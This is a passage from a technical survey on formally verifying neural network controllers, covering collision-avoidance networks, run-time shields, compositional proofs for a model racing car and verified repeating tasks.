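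Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic. It encloses each polynomial between piecewise linear bounds and divides the input space into cells, creating one linear query in the standard form for each cell. An existing verifier, nnenum, then lists every region in which a linear query fails. For one collision-avoidance network, expanding the formula naively could have produced 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

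Some of these failures come only from the approximation. Mosaic can identify them because every ReLU stays either active or inactive within each listed region, so the network is a linear function there. This function can be substituted into the original polynomial condition, and an SMT solver can then search for a real violation. The solver needs only one variable per network input, instead of one or more per neuron. For ReLU networks on a bounded range of inputs, the algorithm always eventually ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample.

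### Cruise control and an airship

The cruise control model of Teuber and colleagues has the same invariant as the braking car, with distance and speed measured relative to a lead car. They used reinforcement learning to train a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs, and the check found unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The new network passed the check, except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. The proof took 124 seconds.

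For comparison, the VerSAILLE evaluation also ran four reachability tools from the 2022 competition on 0.009% of the same state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the others returned "unknown". The comparison somewhat favours VerSAILLE, because VerSAILLE starts from an invariant that a person has already proved. The model also makes the controller's task easier by allowing a braking rate of 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

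In another case study, a network steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. It never crashed in a test of 30,000 steps, yet the check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Both the training and the test drew the turbulence uniformly at random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred.

### Airborne collision avoidance

The largest case study uses VerticalCAS, a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced them as open-source examples inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, and they are not the system used on aircraft. Like the ACAS Xu networks whose safety Bak and Tran refuted, they were trained to reproduce a computed table of advisories. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs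 and chooses among nine advisories. The previous advisory determines which network is used.

Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from an earlier proof about ACAS X. They assumed an intruder in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds away and within 8,000 feet vertically, and left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which was also left out of the earlier proof.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | First counterexample after |
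|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 83 min |
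| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 32 min |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network changes the advice to a descent. Six seconds later the aircraft come dangerously close, although a different advisory would have kept them apart. In the unsafe cases, most of the verification time went into listing all the failing regions, of which each network had between 5,000 and 49,000.

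The two positive results do not make the whole system safe, because an advisory from a safe network can switch the system to one of the six unsafe ones. They also hold only if the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

### Overriding the network at run time

If a network fails the check, the condition from step 3 can still be applied while the controller runs. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe two ways to do this. A monitor can replace each forbidden action with that of a fallback controller, or a shield can choose the permitted action that the network rates highest. They proved an envelope safe for highway driving in a single lane, then checked a network trained by reinforcement learning in a public driving simulator.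 The check took 3.6 hours and found 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic, and a modified network also failed.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, do not need a ready-made envelope. They build the fallback controller from the network itself. Their method searches for a short program that imitates the network's actions and avoids unsafe states in simulation. For an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright, one such program was

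action = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular velocity

A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier function that proves the program safe. If it finds none, the method halves the range of starting states and tries again, then covers the remaining starting states with further programs. This process is not guaranteed to end, but it did on all 15 test systems.

While the system runs, a monitor predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the program's invariant, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the program's action, which is certain to keep the state inside the invariant.

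This proves the monitored system safe, but it proves nothing about the network, which can behave in ways that the program does not. Zhu and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The last two columns in this selection give the average number of steps until the system settled:

| System | State variables | Failures without monitor | Interventions | Extra running time | Network with monitor | Program alone |
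|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The monitor prevented every failure. The monitored network also settled faster than the program in all 15 systems, which is the reason for keeping the network. Zhu and colleagues compare the monitored network only with the program, so their figures do not show how much the monitor slows the network's settling. On the oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. A more flexible invariant forbids fewer harmless actions but takes longer to evaluate. On a self-driving task, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4% and increased the extra running time from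 7% to 27%.

The proof covers only the moments when the controller acts, every hundredth of a second, and it uses an approximation of the physical equations. Proofs in differential dynamic logic also cover the time between those moments.

### Shields during training

A shield added after training has to correct a network that was trained without it. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) therefore turn the shield on during training. The shield's fallback is a sequence of linear controllers from classical control theory. The shielded networks received more reward than networks trained without a shield on 19 of 24 tasks, but 60% as much on two of the others.

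The largest system that Xiong and Jagannathan could verify had 896 state variables, far more than any other system described here, but it consisted of 32 copies of one helicopter model with 28 variables. Their method requires linear dynamics and treats any deviation from them as bounded noise. Most of the guarantees are also limited in time, because the verification covers only 500 or 1,000 steps unless the reachable sets close earlier. Zhu and colleagues' tool, which aims to guarantee safety for unlimited time, found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of the 20 systems on which Xiong and Jagannathan compared the two.

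A fixed shield can also limit learning by forbidding safe actions that its own simple controller would never need. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) updates the shield and its invariant as the network improves. This outperformed a fixed shield on 4 of 10 tasks, two of them by a wide margin. On most tasks, however, computing new shields took most of the training time, in one case seven of slightly more than seven hours. A person also has to supply the first safe shield and a worst-case model of the environment.

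### When nobody has a safe controller

A neural network can still be useful when a proven safe controller is available. For many tasks, safety alone is easy, as with the car that always brakes, and the network is needed to choose well among the other actions that the envelope permits. A trained network can also help produce the safe controller. Zhu and colleagues found cases in which they could not train a simple safe program directly but could derive one from a trained network.

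The objection has more force where the envelope is hard to find or to prove. Proofs in differential dynamic logic have usually needed an expert, but language models have begun to do this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5 propose proofs, which KeYmaera X checked, and revise them after each failure. A mistake by the language model cannot produce a false proof, because KeYmaera X accepts only valid steps. The system proved all five test problems, for at most $24 each, while KeYmaera X's own automation could prove none of them. One of the five, the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days.

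When Kabra and colleagues had the system find the envelope as well as prove it, it succeeded on four of the five problems and failed on the cooling system, with a limit of $10 per problem. All five problems came with equations for the physics, which every method in this family needs. Even *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which learns the dynamics from data and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, assumes a backup controller with a known invariant set that contains every starting state.

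Teuber and colleagues report that, in their experience, a shortage of available networks that are actually safe over an infinite horizon limits further case studies.

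## Dividing a task into separately verified subtasks

A lap of a race track lasts too long for the forward methods, and an invariant that covers all of its corners is hard to write down. A single corner takes only a few seconds, which is short enough for bounded reachability. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, use it to prove that a car gets safely through each kind of corner. They then extend the proof from one corner to the next by induction over subtasks instead of time steps.

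The test case is the F1/10, a model racing car about a tenth the size of a real one. A neural network steers it using LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object along each of its laser rays. The real sensor has 1,081 rays. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, had already tried to verify such a car on one right turn lasting 7 seconds. With 21 rays, they verified 7 of 12 networks. With 41 rays, they verified neither of two networks, though for one of them only 2 of 100 verification runs were unfinished after a day. With 61 rays, they had no success. They found that the effort grows exponentially with the number of rays, and suggested using the structure of the track to avoid verifying long drives.

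### Preconditions and postconditions

The idea comes from proofs about computer programs. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a set of rules for such proofs, built on statements of the form

{P} S {Q}

The notation {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before program part S runs, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. If {P} S₁ {Q} and {Q} S₂ {R} are both true, then running S₁ and then S₂ leads from P to R. For example, a fast search through a list may require the list to be sorted. A sorting routine has "the list is sorted" as its postcondition, so a programmer can prove the two routines separately and still be sure that the search works after the sort, however the sorting is done.

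Ivanov and colleagues treat each subtask of a controller as such a program part. The precondition becomes a pre-region, the set of states in which the subtask must begin, and the postcondition becomes a post-region, the set in which it must end. Hoare's original rules do not guarantee that S finishes. A car that stops in the middle of a corner is safe but does not complete the lap, so the conditions below also require every subtask to finish.

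### Four conditions and what they prove

A mode is the kind of subtask the system is currently in, such as "sharp right turn". When a subtask ends, the system switches to a new mode at once, and the environment determines which one. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that covers the same method, treats the environment as an adversary that picks the worst possible order of subtasks. The proof therefore has to allow for every order. It needs four conditions:

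1. Every starting state lies in the pre-region of its mode.
2. Every state in a post-region triggers a switch to a new mode.
3. From every state in the pre-region of a mode, the closed loop reaches that mode's post-region after a finite time. It stays safe on the way and triggers no switch before it arrives.
4. Whenever a switch takes the system out of a post-region, the new state lies in the pre-region of the new mode.

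Ivanov and colleagues call conditions 1 and 2 compatibility conditions, because their algorithm generates only regions that satisfy them. Conditions 3 and 4 are the verification conditions, which must still be proved.

The four conditions imply that after any number n of completed subtasks, the system is in a pre-region and has been safe up to that point. For n = 0, this follows from condition 1, since condition 3 makes every state in a pre-region safe. Suppose it is true for some n. By condition 3, the system travels safely to the post-region of its current mode without switching early. It switches there by condition 2, and by condition 4 it arrives in the pre-region of the next mode, whichever mode that is. The statement is therefore true for n + 1, and by induction for every n. This also proves the progress part of the result, that the system never stops completing subtasks.

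This covers every moment only if infinitely many subtasks cannot fit into a finite period, which Ivanov and colleagues assume. The assumption clearly holds for the car, because its speed is limited and it has to drive the length of a whole segment before the next switch.

The verifier can only check safety properties, so it proves arrival by a deadline. If each subtask has a deadline of D seconds, n subtasks take at most n·D seconds.

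Condition 3 needs one proof per mode, and condition 4 needs one check per ordered pair of modes. With five kinds of track segment, that means 5 proofs and 25 checks. These 30 results cover all of the about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 segments, as well as every longer track.

### Why the error does not build up

As with an inductive invariant, every proof starts from a fixed set, here the pre-region, so errors do not carry over from one corner to the next.

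As a simplified example, suppose that a car that enters a segment at most e centimetres from the middle of the corridor leaves it at most e/2 + 3 centimetres from the middle. If the pre-region allows 8 centimetres, the car leaves each segment within 7, which fits into the next pre-region, so it stays within 8 centimetres at every segment boundary, however many segments follow. If the pre-region allows only 4 centimetres, the car may leave at 5, so condition 4 fails even though the car is no less safe. The condition holds when e/2 + 3 ≤ e, so the pre-region must allow at least 6 centimetres.

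If the verifier's over-approximation adds 1 centimetre, the requirement becomes e/2 + 4 ≤ e, so the pre-region must allow at least 8 centimetres. A wider pre-region leaves more room for this error but makes condition 3 harder to prove, because the verifier has to follow more states through the corner.

### Finding the regions from simulated runs

A person could choose the regions by hand, but Ivanov and colleagues compute them. Their algorithm has three stages:

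1. Train one policy for each mode by reinforcement learning. Each training run starts at a random state in a provisional pre-region, and the reward encourages the policy to reach a provisional post-region.
2. Simulate the trained policies and compute pre- and post-regions that agree with the results.
3. Ask a verifier to prove condition 3 for these regions.

If stage 2 or 3 fails, the user changes the rewards or the provisional regions and starts again.

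The regions in stage 2 are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The simulations provide two kinds of examples that constrain these boxes. An unsafe example is a state from which a run crashed, so the pre-region must not contain it. An implication example is a pair of states in which the second follows from the first. For instance, if a run from state *a* at the start of a corner ends in state *b*, then a pre-region that contains *a* requires a post-region that contains *b*. Other pairs link the end of one segment to the start of the next.

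Each box begins as small as the compatibility conditions allow. The algorithm then looks for a violated implication example, one whose first state is inside its box but whose second state is outside the box it should be in. It enlarges the second box just enough to include the missing state, and repeats this until no violations remain. If a box has to include an unsafe example or grow past its permitted limits, no set of boxes fits the evidence and the stage fails. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the procedure ends after at most as many rounds as there are implication examples. They also prove that it finds the smallest boxes that fit, because it adds only states that every fitting set of boxes must contain.

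After computing a set of boxes, the algorithm simulates more runs from inside them, adds any new violations to its evidence and computes the boxes again. In the simplified example, a box of 4 centimetres would grow to 5, then 5.5, then 5.75, but never reach the required 6. Regions computed from simulations can therefore be slightly too small. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the computed regions a little for the final proof because, they explain, the verifier over-approximates.

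Condition 4 is easy to check for the racing car. Each segment has its own coordinate system, so a switch changes the coordinates but does not move the car. It is enough to confirm that the corners of one box, after the change of coordinates, lie inside another box. Nearly all of the computation goes into condition 3.

### When the car misjudges the segment

The car has to decide which of its policies to use, but its only information is the laser scan. Ivanov and colleagues train another network, the mode predictor, to recognise the current segment from the scan.

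The lasers in the model reach 5 metres. If the corner of a sharp turn is farther away than that, the scan looks the same as in a straight corridor, so no predictor based on the scan can always be right. A proof that assumed correct predictions would not apply to this car.

Condition 3 therefore applies to the whole controller, meaning the predictor and all the policies it can select. The proof for a sharp right turn, for example, must cover the case where the car begins the segment with the policy for another kind of segment. Starting with the wrong policy does no harm if that policy keeps the car near the middle of the corridor and the predictor corrects itself in time. In simulations, the predictor was sometimes wrong far from the corner but then switched to the correct mode for the rest of the turn.

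The predictor consists of six small networks. Five are exit detectors, one per mode, which check at each step whether the car has left its current segment. When a detector signals an exit, the sixth network selects a new mode. Ivanov and colleagues also trained the exit detectors to recognise scans from the wrong kind of segment, so if the sixth network selects the wrong mode, that mode's detector should trigger a new selection at the next step.

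This design makes verification harder. The predictor stores its last output, so the verifier has to track that output as part of the state. When the predictor gives one output for some states in a set and a different output for others, the verifier has to follow both cases.

### Training and verifying the racing car

The tracks consist of five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. The corridor is 1.5 metres wide. The state has four variables, two for position and one each for heading and speed, and a state is safe if the centre of the car is at least 15 centimetres from every wall. The policy takes 21 laser distances, spread over 230 degrees, as input and sets the steering angle ten times a second.

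The throttle is constant, and in the model the speed v changes at a rate of 1.633·(2.4 − v), so a car that starts at 2.4 metres per second stays at that speed. The pre-region contains only this speed, so only three of the four variables vary, which makes the problem easier.

Ivanov and colleagues trained two policies, one for each kind of right turn. Each is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took about 15 minutes to train. For left turns, the car uses the same policies with the laser readings and the steering mirrored, and on straights it uses the policy for 90-degree turns. The rewards had to teach the car both to avoid crashes and to leave each turn in a consistent position, so that the segments would fit together. Ivanov and colleagues repeated the procedure three or four times with different rewards before the verification succeeded.

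For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single policies on one complete track, with five training runs each for networks of 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer. None completed a lap safely. Single policies that received the car's exact position instead of laser readings also failed. The researchers acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked, but their result still shows that dividing the task helped with training as well as with the proof.

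The computed pre-region is the same for all five modes, because any segment can follow any other. The car must be between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall, which is to the right of the middle, and its heading may vary by about 0.006 radians (0.36 degrees) in total. The region is 24 centimetres long in the direction of travel, because the car may cross into a new segment just after the controller has acted, and it covers 24 centimetres in the tenth of a second before the next decision.

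To prove condition 3 for the turns, Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig. They split the enlarged pre-region into squares of 5 by 5 millimetres, 20 across and 50 along the corridor. This gives 1,000 separate verification runs, or instances, for each turn. They also verified a simpler version that ignores the delay, in which the car always switches exactly at the boundary. That version needs only the 20 squares across the corridor. The table gives the average time for each instance and the total for each turn:

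| Turn | Average time, with delay | Total for 1,000 instances | Average time, no delay | Total for 20 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 5.80 h | 5,800 h | 2.18 h | 44 h |
| 90° left | 7.08 h | 7,080 h | 2.38 h | 48 h |
| 120° right | 12.22 h | 12,220 h | 2.97 h | 59 h |
| 120° left | 11.41 h | 11,410 h | 2.87 h | 57 h |
| All four | | 36,510 h | | 208 h |

The full proof took about 36,500 instance-hours. The instances are independent and can run in parallel, so the proof would take at least 19 days on the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used, with every core busy. Most of this time is due to a delay of a tenth of a second, which multiplies the number of instances by 50 and makes each one slower. Ignoring the delay would reduce the total by a factor of about 175, but the proof would not apply to a controller that acts only ten times a second.

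The left turns needed their own proofs, although their policies are mirror images of the right-turn policies. The mode predictor is not symmetric, so the controller as a whole may behave differently on left and right turns.

### Where the computing time goes

Following the sets of states through the neural networks took only about 5% of the time. Most of the rest went into computing the car's motion and, especially, the laser readings.

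A ray can hit different walls from different states in the same set. The verifier then has to treat each wall as a separate branch, and every branch can split again at the next step. The turns produced between 7 and 15 branches per instance on average, but some instances had more than 70 and took over 60 hours. The 120-degree turns were the slowest because they have a larger open space in which rays can reach different walls, and the car has to steer harder.

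Readings from rays that meet a wall at a shallow angle are also very sensitive to the heading, because these rays travel a long way along the corridor before reaching the wall. For a car in the middle of the corridor, the ray 11.5 degrees to one side of its heading hits the wall after 3.76 metres. Turning the car by 0.36 degrees, the full range of headings in the pre-region, can change this distance by 12 centimetres. The same turn changes the reading of a ray pointing almost straight at the wall by about 0.2 millimetres. A narrow range of headings therefore produces a wide range of network inputs.

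Verification was much faster for a second version of the car, which has no lasers. Its policies receive the car's exact position relative to the corner and its heading, and the car is always told its current mode. Each right turn needed 24 instances of less than five minutes on average, so the two right turns together took about 3.6 instance-hours, compared with about 18,000 for the laser version. The pre-region was also wider, at 30 centimetres. Part of the difference may come from the size of the policies, which had only 16 neurons per layer, rather than from the absence of lasers.

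### A straight of any length

The turns have a fixed size, so a deadline of a few seconds is enough for each one. A straight can be arbitrarily long, and it is impossible to write a separate forward proof for every length, so the proof for straights needs an induction inside the subtask.

A one-step invariant is a set of states that the car never leaves. Boxes, each made of a range of positions across the corridor and a range of headings, do not work well as one-step invariants here. If a box's right edge is 85 centimetres from the left wall, and the car is exactly on that edge and pointing very slightly to the right, it leaves the box as soon as it moves. This is not dangerous, because the policy steers the car back later, but it means the box is not closed under one step.

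Ivanov and colleagues use a recurrent set instead, a set that the car may leave as long as it comes back. Let Q be the range of sideways positions, headings and speeds that the post-region allows, and let R be a smaller set inside Q. The verifier proves two statements:

1. From every state in the pre-region, the car safely reaches R before it could have driven the length of the shortest permitted straight.
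2. From every state in R, the car returns to R after some number of steps, at least a fixed distance farther down the corridor. In the meantime, it never leaves Q.

The first statement establishes that the car enters R, and the second can then be applied repeatedly for as long as the corridor continues. Wherever the straight ends, the car is in Q and therefore in the post-region. The fixed distance guarantees that the car reaches the end.

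The second statement needs only one proof for the whole corridor, because the laser readings in a straight section do not depend on how far along it the car is. That proof was a single instance and took about two minutes, while the first statement needed 20 instances averaging 56 minutes each.

Like k-induction, this argument allows several steps instead of one. It also implies that an ordinary invariant exists, namely the set of all states the car passes through between two visits to R. That set probably has a complicated shape, but nobody has to describe it. The person only has to find R, and the forward computation covers the states in between. A set the system keeps returning to is also useful for cyclic tasks.

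### What the proof covers

The proof covers driving for any length of time on any track made of these five segment types, including tracks unknown at training time. Verifying a longer track takes no extra computation and loses no precision.

The proof requires the car to enter each segment within a small set of states, the pre-region. It does not cover a car that enters 10 centimetres to the left of the middle, even though that car is far from any wall, or a car that starts from rest, because the pre-region requires full speed. Such cars may still be safe, but the proof does not guarantee it. The model has no disturbances, and even a small one could turn the car by a third of a degree and take it out of the pre-region. If the model included disturbances, the policies would have to bring the car back into the pre-region from a wider range of states.

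The proof also relies on the model of the lasers. In the 2019 study, Ivanov and colleagues tested 12 controllers on a real car, ten times each, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. With the reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, compared with only 76 when they were uncovered. A reflected ray does not return to the sensor, so the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. One controller that had passed the verification crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces uncovered. When the researchers added missing rays to the simulator, it also crashed in most simulated runs, but they could not train a policy that coped with the fault. The 2021 study uses the same model of the lasers, without such faults, and was done entirely in simulation.

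Like Mandal and colleagues' chain of certificates, this method produces new policies together with their proof. But the spacecraft passes through its stages in a fixed order and then stops. The car's segments can follow one another in any order, indefinitely, because they all share one pre-region.

### Choosing the subtasks

In the racing study, people divided the task by choosing the five segment types, designing the rewards for each phase of a turn and deciding to treat straights separately. Many tasks lack the natural boundaries that a race track has.

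Jothimurugan lists automatically dividing a task into simpler subtasks as an open problem. Another part of the dissertation partly automates this for training. A user describes the task in a formal language, for example "reach region A, then region B, and avoid the obstacle". An algorithm turns the description into a graph whose edges are subtasks, trains a policy for each edge and plans a route through the graph. This increases the chance of completing the task but does not prove that the policies are safe.

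Jothimurugan also names the need for an exact model of the environment as a limitation, and proposes replacing the verifier with statistical tests that would give each subtask a probability of success. The dissertation leaves open whether the verification conditions can be adapted to such tests. The answer would affect what the method can guarantee over long periods. If each subtask succeeds with probability 0.999, whatever happened before, a sequence of 1,000 subtasks succeeds with probability of about 37%, and an endless sequence eventually fails with probability 1.

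A related problem is how to order subtasks whose policies are already trained. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) points out that checking a finished controller does not show how to combine several. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) search for an order they can prove correct. They start with a set of trained policies, each of which flies a drone to one region, and a task written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Their program translates the task into a graph that records which parts are complete. Each edge is a reach-avoid subtask, which the program tries to verify by computing reachable sets under a suitable policy. If verification fails, the program goes back and tries another policy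 or another path through the graph.

In one test, the drone had to visit two regions in any order and avoid two obstacles. The program found a sequence that provably does this, with three time steps for each region. In another, the drone could choose between two regions, but one of the two policies was deliberately trained poorly, on 100 data points instead of 16,000. The program could not verify that policy and proved the task with the other one. In a third test, it found no solution because the drone entered a forbidden region on the way. A solution may still exist in such cases, since the program works with over-approximations and does not try every combination. The drone model is linear and has six state variables.

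Wang and colleagues start each subtask from the enclosure computed at the end of the previous one instead of from a fixed pre-region, so they do not need to find a region that fits every possible successor. As a result, the approximation error carries over from one subtask to the next, and each proof covers only one finite sequence of subtasks.

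## Tasks that repeat without end, with bounded and random disturbances

A proof about a drone that visits a fixed list of regions can stop when the drone finishes, but a patrol robot repeats its round forever. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) presents VEL-∞, a method for tasks that repeat in this way. VEL-∞ trains and verifies one policy for each leg of the round, then proves that the last leg ends in states from which the first leg can begin again.

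### A language for repeating tasks

The user describes the task in a small formal language. "Achieve φ" requires the system to reach a state that satisfies φ, a combination of linear inequalities such as 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6. "Ensure φ" requires φ to hold throughout a task, and "repeat" requires the system to carry out a task endlessly. A semicolon puts tasks in order, and "or" gives a choice between tasks.

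One test task takes place on a map of nine square rooms, each one unit wide. A point moves by up to 0.1 units along each axis per step, and a small random disturbance shifts it. It has to enter one room and then circle through four others for ever:

(room 1,2; repeat (room 3,2; room 3,3; room 2,3; room 2,2)) ensure outside the walls

Here "room 1,2" is short for "achieve the centre of room 1,2". As in Jothimurugan's training method, a program turns the description into a graph whose edges are subtasks that lead from one region to another. The word "repeat" adds an edge from the last region back to the first, creating a cycle. Staying in one place is also a cycle, with a single subtask that begins and ends in the same region.

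### Closing the cycle

VEL-∞ handles each edge in three steps:

1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning, with penalties for being outside the goal region and for breaking the safety condition.
2. Replace the network with a simpler policy and compute enclosures forward, for every disturbance in W, until the whole enclosure lies in the goal region. The number of steps this takes is the cost of the edge.
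3. Shrink the goal region to a box around the final enclosure. The next subtask has to work only from this box.

A version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, determines which edge comes next. It finally selects the cycle with the fewest steps, using the length of the path leading to the cycle only to break ties.

Each leg begins where the previous one ended, so proving a single lap safe is an ordinary bounded reachability problem. For the proof to cover every lap, the last leg's final states must also lie inside the box from which the cycle began. Suppose a cart shuttles between points A and B, starting within 10 centimetres of A. The verifier shows that the first leg ends within 8 centimetres of B. If it also shows that the return leg, started anywhere in that range, ends within 9 centimetres of A, the same proof applies to every later lap. If it can only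 show that the return leg ends within 12 centimetres of A, the proof covers only the first lap.

The box at the start of the cycle is therefore an invariant the system returns to once per lap. Approximation errors still pass from leg to leg within a lap, but they do not reach the next lap, which starts from the original box. The racing car needed one pre-region for all its segments because they could come in any order. In VEL-∞ the subtasks follow a set order, so each region only has to suit the next subtask.

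### The proof is about a linear policy

The policy that VEL-∞ verifies is not the neural network. In the nine rooms, the network trained for the leg from room (2, 2) to room (3, 2) ran into a wall, so no verifier could have proved it safe. Wang and Zhu use the network as a teacher for a time-varying linear policy:

action at step t = K(t) · state + b(t)

The matrix K(t) and the vector b(t) change at each step of the leg. In the nine rooms they contain six numbers per step. In a process called distillation, an optimisation program chooses these numbers so that the actions stay as close as possible to the network's while the verification still succeeds.

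A linear policy is much easier to verify because it has no ReLUs for the enclosures to pass through. Over a short time step, it can also closely imitate a network near one trajectory. But the proof does not cover the original network, and the linear policy's formula depends on the time step. If something outside the model delays the robot by ten steps, the policy applies the formula for step 30 to a state the robot should have reached at step 20.

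### Eight tasks

Wang and Zhu obtained verified policies for all eight of their test tasks:

| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Nine rooms | enter one room, then circle through four others for ever |
| Sixteen rooms | circle for ever on either of two routes |
| Car in a valley | drive back and forth between the two hilltops |
| Flat map | reach the yellow region and stay there |
| Flat map | alternate between yellow and red, and avoid blue |
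| Cart on a spring | reach the equilibrium and stay there |
| Planar quadrotor | reach the equilibrium and stay there |
| Planar quadrotor | fly round three positions for ever |

The quadrotor has the largest state, with six variables: two for position, one for tilt and their three rates of change.

Wang and Zhu gave the quadrotor cycles of three, four, five and six subtasks. The number of simulated training steps grew in proportion to the number of subtasks, as expected when each subtask is a separate training problem of similar size. The number of state variables stayed the same, so the experiment does not test how well the method works on a more complex machine.

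Wang and Zhu also compared VEL-∞ with five methods that train on formal task descriptions without proving anything. VEL-∞ needed the fewest training steps on every task except staying in the yellow region. One of the five was the graph-based training method from Jothimurugan's dissertation, which has no equivalent of "repeat". Wang and Zhu wrote out five laps for it, and it needed about ten times as many training steps because it learned each lap separately. Proving that a cycle closes also saves training, because the policies for one lap can be reused for all the others.

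Wang and Zhu note that the method needs a known model of the environment, made up of polynomial and trigonometric terms, and that computing reachable sets for more complex dynamics may take too long. They also note that the language covers only part of temporal logic. It cannot express "whenever the battery runs low, go to the charger", for example, because the order of subtasks cannot depend on events. The method in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* needs only a simulator and a bound on the disturbance, rather than a known model, but it covers only tasks that end.

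VEL-∞ also requires success under every possible sequence of disturbances, however unlikely. Wang and Zhu suggest probabilistic analysis of the subtasks as future work.

### How small risks add up

Even a success probability of 0.999 per subtask gives no guarantee for an endless task, because the probability that every subtask so far has succeeded tends to zero. That probability falls to one half after 693 subtasks, which take less than an hour at five seconds each.

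The system has a positive chance of succeeding forever only if the risk shrinks from one subtask to the next quickly enough for the sum of all the risks to be finite. If the first subtask fails with probability 0.001 and each later one is half as likely to fail as the one before, the total risk stays below 0.002. But the risk does not shrink when a robot repeats the same lap under the same conditions.

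If 0.999 is only a proven lower bound on the probability that each subtask succeeds, the guaranteed probability of success approaches zero over many laps, but the robot may still be perfectly safe. If every subtask really does fail with probability 0.001 or more, the robot is certain to fail eventually.

### Noise without a limit

Under some kinds of noise, no policy can guarantee permanent safety. Suppose the closed loop in the running example becomes x′ = 0.2x + w, where w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. From x = 0, the next state is unsafe if |w| > 1, which is more than four standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 0.00006. The probability is higher from any other state in [−1, 1], so the chance of surviving 100,000 steps is less than 0.2%. Even a policy that reduced the closed loop to x′ = w would still face a risk of about 0.00006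 at every step.

If the noise never exceeds 0.8 in size, however, |x′| is at most 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant and the system is safe for ever. Cutting the normal distribution off at ±0.8 removes only about one value in 700. Whether the system is safe for ever therefore depends on the rarest values of the noise, which are also the hardest to measure.

The same problem arises when the policy itself is random. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number, to represent uncertainty about what it has learned. As a controller, it draws new weights at every step. The distributions are usually normal, so neither the weights nor the action has an upper limit. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) concludes that such controllers are usually unsafe by default. It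 also argues that a high probability of safety is not enough for a widely used product, because with a 99.9% guarantee, a thousand out of a million vehicles could still fail.

Lechner and colleagues cut off the tails of the weight distributions. The controller rejects any weight that differs from its mean by more than a fixed amount, and the proof covers every network that the remaining weights can form. They train a second, ordinary network to represent an invariant, using a loop in which a solver searches for counterexamples over states and permitted weights together. If the proof succeeds, the controller is certain to stay safe forever, even though its actions are random.

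Lechner and colleagues tested an unstable linear system and an inverted pendulum with two state variables each, and a collision-avoidance task with three. When the first layer had fixed weights, they could let the other weights vary by two standard deviations on all three tasks. When every weight was random, the limit was half a standard deviation for the linear system and one and a half for the other two tasks. The searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on counterexamples, only one of six attempts succeeded. Only the policy was random in these tests, and they leave random environments to future work.

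### Probabilities over a few steps

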